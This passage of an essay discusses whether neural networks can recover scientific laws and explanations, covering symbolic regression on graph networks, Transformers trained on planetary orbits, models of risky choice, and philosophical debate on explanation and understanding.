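The strict limit worked in all eight of the two- and three-dimensional simulations, and the penalty worked in six. Even when they work, each number in a message usually mixes force components. For example, a network could send Fₓ + Fᵧ and Fₓ − Fᵧ. A force of (3, 1) would then give the message (4, 2), and the second part of the network can recover the 3 as half the sum and the 1 as half the difference. Labeling the first number "horizontal force" would be wrong, even though the whole message carries the force.

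The next step was symbolic regression, a program that combines variables and operations into formulas, keeps the ones that fit best, and varies them further. Cranmer and colleagues had it choose the formula at which the error dropped most for the added complexity. Fitting φ and ψ separately makes the search feasible. If each could be any of a billion formulas, there would be 10¹⁸ combinations to consider together, but only two billion formulas to consider one part at a time. For the attraction in three dimensions, the program found

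message ≈ (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy) × m₂ / r³

where Δx and Δy are the distances between the particles along two axes, and m₂ is the mass of the particle that attracts. Dividing Δx by r gives a direction, which leaves a strength of m₂/r², as in Newton's law. The mass of the receiving particle drops out because the network predicts acceleration. The method did not always recover a law, particularly when the messages were not compact. A variant that outputs an energy, like the Hamiltonian networks, gave the correct formula for the energy of two charges.

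The researchers already knew the law in these cases. They then used the method on a simulation of the universe to predict how much more matter than average surrounds each of 215,854 clumps of dark matter, called halos. The extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. To test it on unfamiliar cases, they hid the densest 20% of halos and repeated the procedure, which produced a formula of the same form.

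| Average error | Halos used for training | Hidden, denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula fitted the familiar halos less well than the network did, but it fitted the unfamiliar ones much better. It evidently captured a regularity that the network had only approximated. People can also read the formula, which gives more weight to nearby halos than to distant ones and to heavy neighbours than to light ones, as physicists would expect. Cranmer and colleagues could not immediately explain its other differences from the hand-designed formula. In Gambhir and colleagues' terms, the formula is interpretable but only partly explainable.

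This is the clearest example of a structured network adding to what people know. However, the designers had built in a large part of the answer by assuming that objects interact in pairs and that the effects add up.

### Orbits with and without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a general network would find a law without an architecture guided by domain theory. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

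They then trained it further to output the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law makes proportional to m₁m₂/r², and used symbolic regression to find a formula for its answers. For one group of solar systems the result was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not contain the distance. Four other groups each gave a different formula, none close to Newton's. A model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time, so the formula search did not cause the errors.

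The Transformer's hidden values may still have contained some information about gravity. The test measures what a network relies on when it learns a related task from limited examples, and the Transformer did not rely on gravity. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves, which was all its original task required. They also note that Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from orbital data in 2023, using a graph network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

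In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker assumptions that would be enough. The earlier Transformer had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers instead. Small errors then built up until simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. To correct this, the team added random noise to the positions during training, which made the network better at recovering from its own errors.

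The network now predicted orbits well, but it worked more like Kepler than Newton. Its hidden values represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less precisely. The last change was to let it see only the two most recent positions. These are enough because of a standard approximation:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. For example, a planet circles at distance 1 from a sun whose pull there is also 1, with Δt = 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199), a straight line leads to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.2² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct point on the circle to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has too little information to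 fit an ellipse, but it can compute this pull.

| Positions the network could see | Match with the force | Match with the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. A designer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would have kept the one that learned Kepler's ellipse and missed the one that learned Newton's force. Liu and colleagues call the restriction to recent positions a minimal assumption. This is true of the general restriction, but they had a reason to try exactly two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs no more.

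They measured these matches with linear probes, which doesn't show whether the network uses the force in its predictions. They acknowledge that the network also does not output an equation. They speculate that a network that computes forces would do better on unfamiliar orbits, and testing this would be a good next step.

### Theories of risky choice

Physicists could check these networks against a known law. Psychologists have no agreed law for how people choose between gambles, so a network might teach them something new. In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices for about 10,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier experiments had used. They trained a series of networks on them, each of which dropped an assumption that the one before had made:

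| What the network may learn | What it still assumes |
|---|---|
| A curve u for the value of money | People add up probability × u(amount) |
| A second curve w for how people weigh probabilities | People add up w(probability) × u(amount) |
| Any way of valuing a gamble | People value each gamble without looking at the other |
| Any way of comparing two gambles | Nothing further about how people combine amounts and probabilities |

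Suppose someone can have $6 for certain or a 1% chance of $500. If value equals money, the gamble is worth 0.01 × $500 = $5, and the person should refuse it. If the person treats 1% like 5%, the gamble is worth $25 to them, and they should accept it. Only the second curve can represent this distortion of probability, so the improvement from adding that curve shows how much such distortions matter.

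With enough data, the least restricted network predicted best, which suggests that people judge a gamble partly by comparing it with the other options. The divided travel-choice network rules out such comparisons, yet it beat the unrestricted network with only a few thousand observations. The two results are compatible if the restriction was only approximately true but still helped in a small sample. People may also choose journeys differently from gambles.

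Peterson and colleagues then restored some structure to the network. Their final model has two curves for money and two for probability, and a network that selects among them based on the gambles. This model predicted nearly as well as the unrestricted network. Psychologists can plot the curves and compare them with older theories, but they still have to work out how the network selects among the curves. The unrestricted network was valuable even though nobody could interpret it, because it showed how much of people's behaviour the interpretable theories had missed.

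### Whether people can do without an explanation

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that, in medicine, proof that a system works can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. Medical theories have also supported treatments that proved useless or harmful when tested. Insisting on a plausible explanation could therefore deprive patients of a more accurate system without making them safer.

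One reply is that testing shows a system to be reliable only for the use tested. The pneumonia model was accurate on hospital records but would have been dangerous as a guide to whom to send home. London could answer that nobody had tested it for that purpose and a proper trial would have exposed the problem, but a trial would have put patients at risk, whereas reading one term of the model did not. A drug also stays the same chemical wherever doctors prescribe it, while a network's inputs may change with new scanners, patients and ways of keeping records. London's argument is strongest when people have tested a system under the conditions in which they will use it and keep checking its results.

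Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only for reasons outside the prophecy, such as the oracle's track record. They want researchers to believe a model because of the content of its explanation. That standard suits science better than clinical care, because a patient needs the right treatment whether or not anyone learns from it. Even scientists can sometimes relax it, as in Gambhir and colleagues' example of a network that imitates a slow physical simulation. The original simulation already gives physicists the explanation, so they can accept an opaque copy if they have checked where it stays accurate.

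Emily Sullivan argued in a 2022 paper that understanding is limited by a lack of evidence linking a model to the phenomenon, rather than by the model's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty". A network that classifies skin lesions can help people understand disease because doctors have independent evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to cancer. A network that supposedly infers sexual orientation from photographs of faces has no comparable evidence behind it, and using a simpler model would not provide that evidence.

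Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that this depends on what "understand" means. They accept the claim for a weak kind of understanding, but hold that people cannot explain a phenomenon with a network they don't understand. The orbit experiments favour this reply. Vafa and colleagues had overwhelming evidence that their Transformer predicted planetary motion, yet its predictions alone did not explain why planets move as they do. Sullivan could fairly respond that they lacked evidence linking the network's hidden values to gravity. But somebody has to look inside the network to get that evidence, so in this case her position leads to much the same work as Räz and Beisbart's.

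Sullivan is right that simplicity is not enough for understanding. The formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is short but useless, while the longer formula for dark matter is more informative because it predicts halos outside the data used to fit it.

### When the theory is wrong, incomplete or missing

A false assumption built into an architecture can be mistaken for something the network learned from the data, as could have happened with the travel-choice network's regular substitution pattern. Peterson and colleagues' method offers some protection, because a designer can relax an assumption and check whether predictions improve. If they do, the assumption was probably reducing accuracy, though a small sample may hide this effect.

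The Standard Model of particle physics describes the known particles and most of their forces. It has passed every test at the Large Hadron Collider, but it is incomplete, and physicists still expect to find something beyond it. King (2024), in *Deep Learning and Model Independence*, distinguishes a theory of the background (what is already known) from a theory of the target (what the search is meant to find). A search designed around one hypothetical particle can be very efficient, but it reveals little about even a slightly different particle.

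King describes an alternative that needs only the background theory. Physicists train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs it, on simulated collisions that follow the Standard Model. The network learns to reconstruct ordinary collisions well, so a large error on a real one suggests that something unusual happened. This method can miss new physics that resembles the background or is easy to reconstruct. The error also doesn't show what is unusual about the collision, and physicists still need to develop a theory of it. In this method, domain theory helps people decide which collisions to examine, even though the network's hidden units have no physical labels.

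Open-ended language has no theory complete enough for either approach. Gambhir and colleagues say flexible architectures such as Transformers suit it because its structure is unknown and highly complex. Apart from a few tasks with compact rules, such as closing a quotation mark, researchers have to rely on named concepts or on studying the network after training. They can still test whether people understand the result, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. For language, they can ask people to predict what the model will do with an unfamiliar text and where it will fail.
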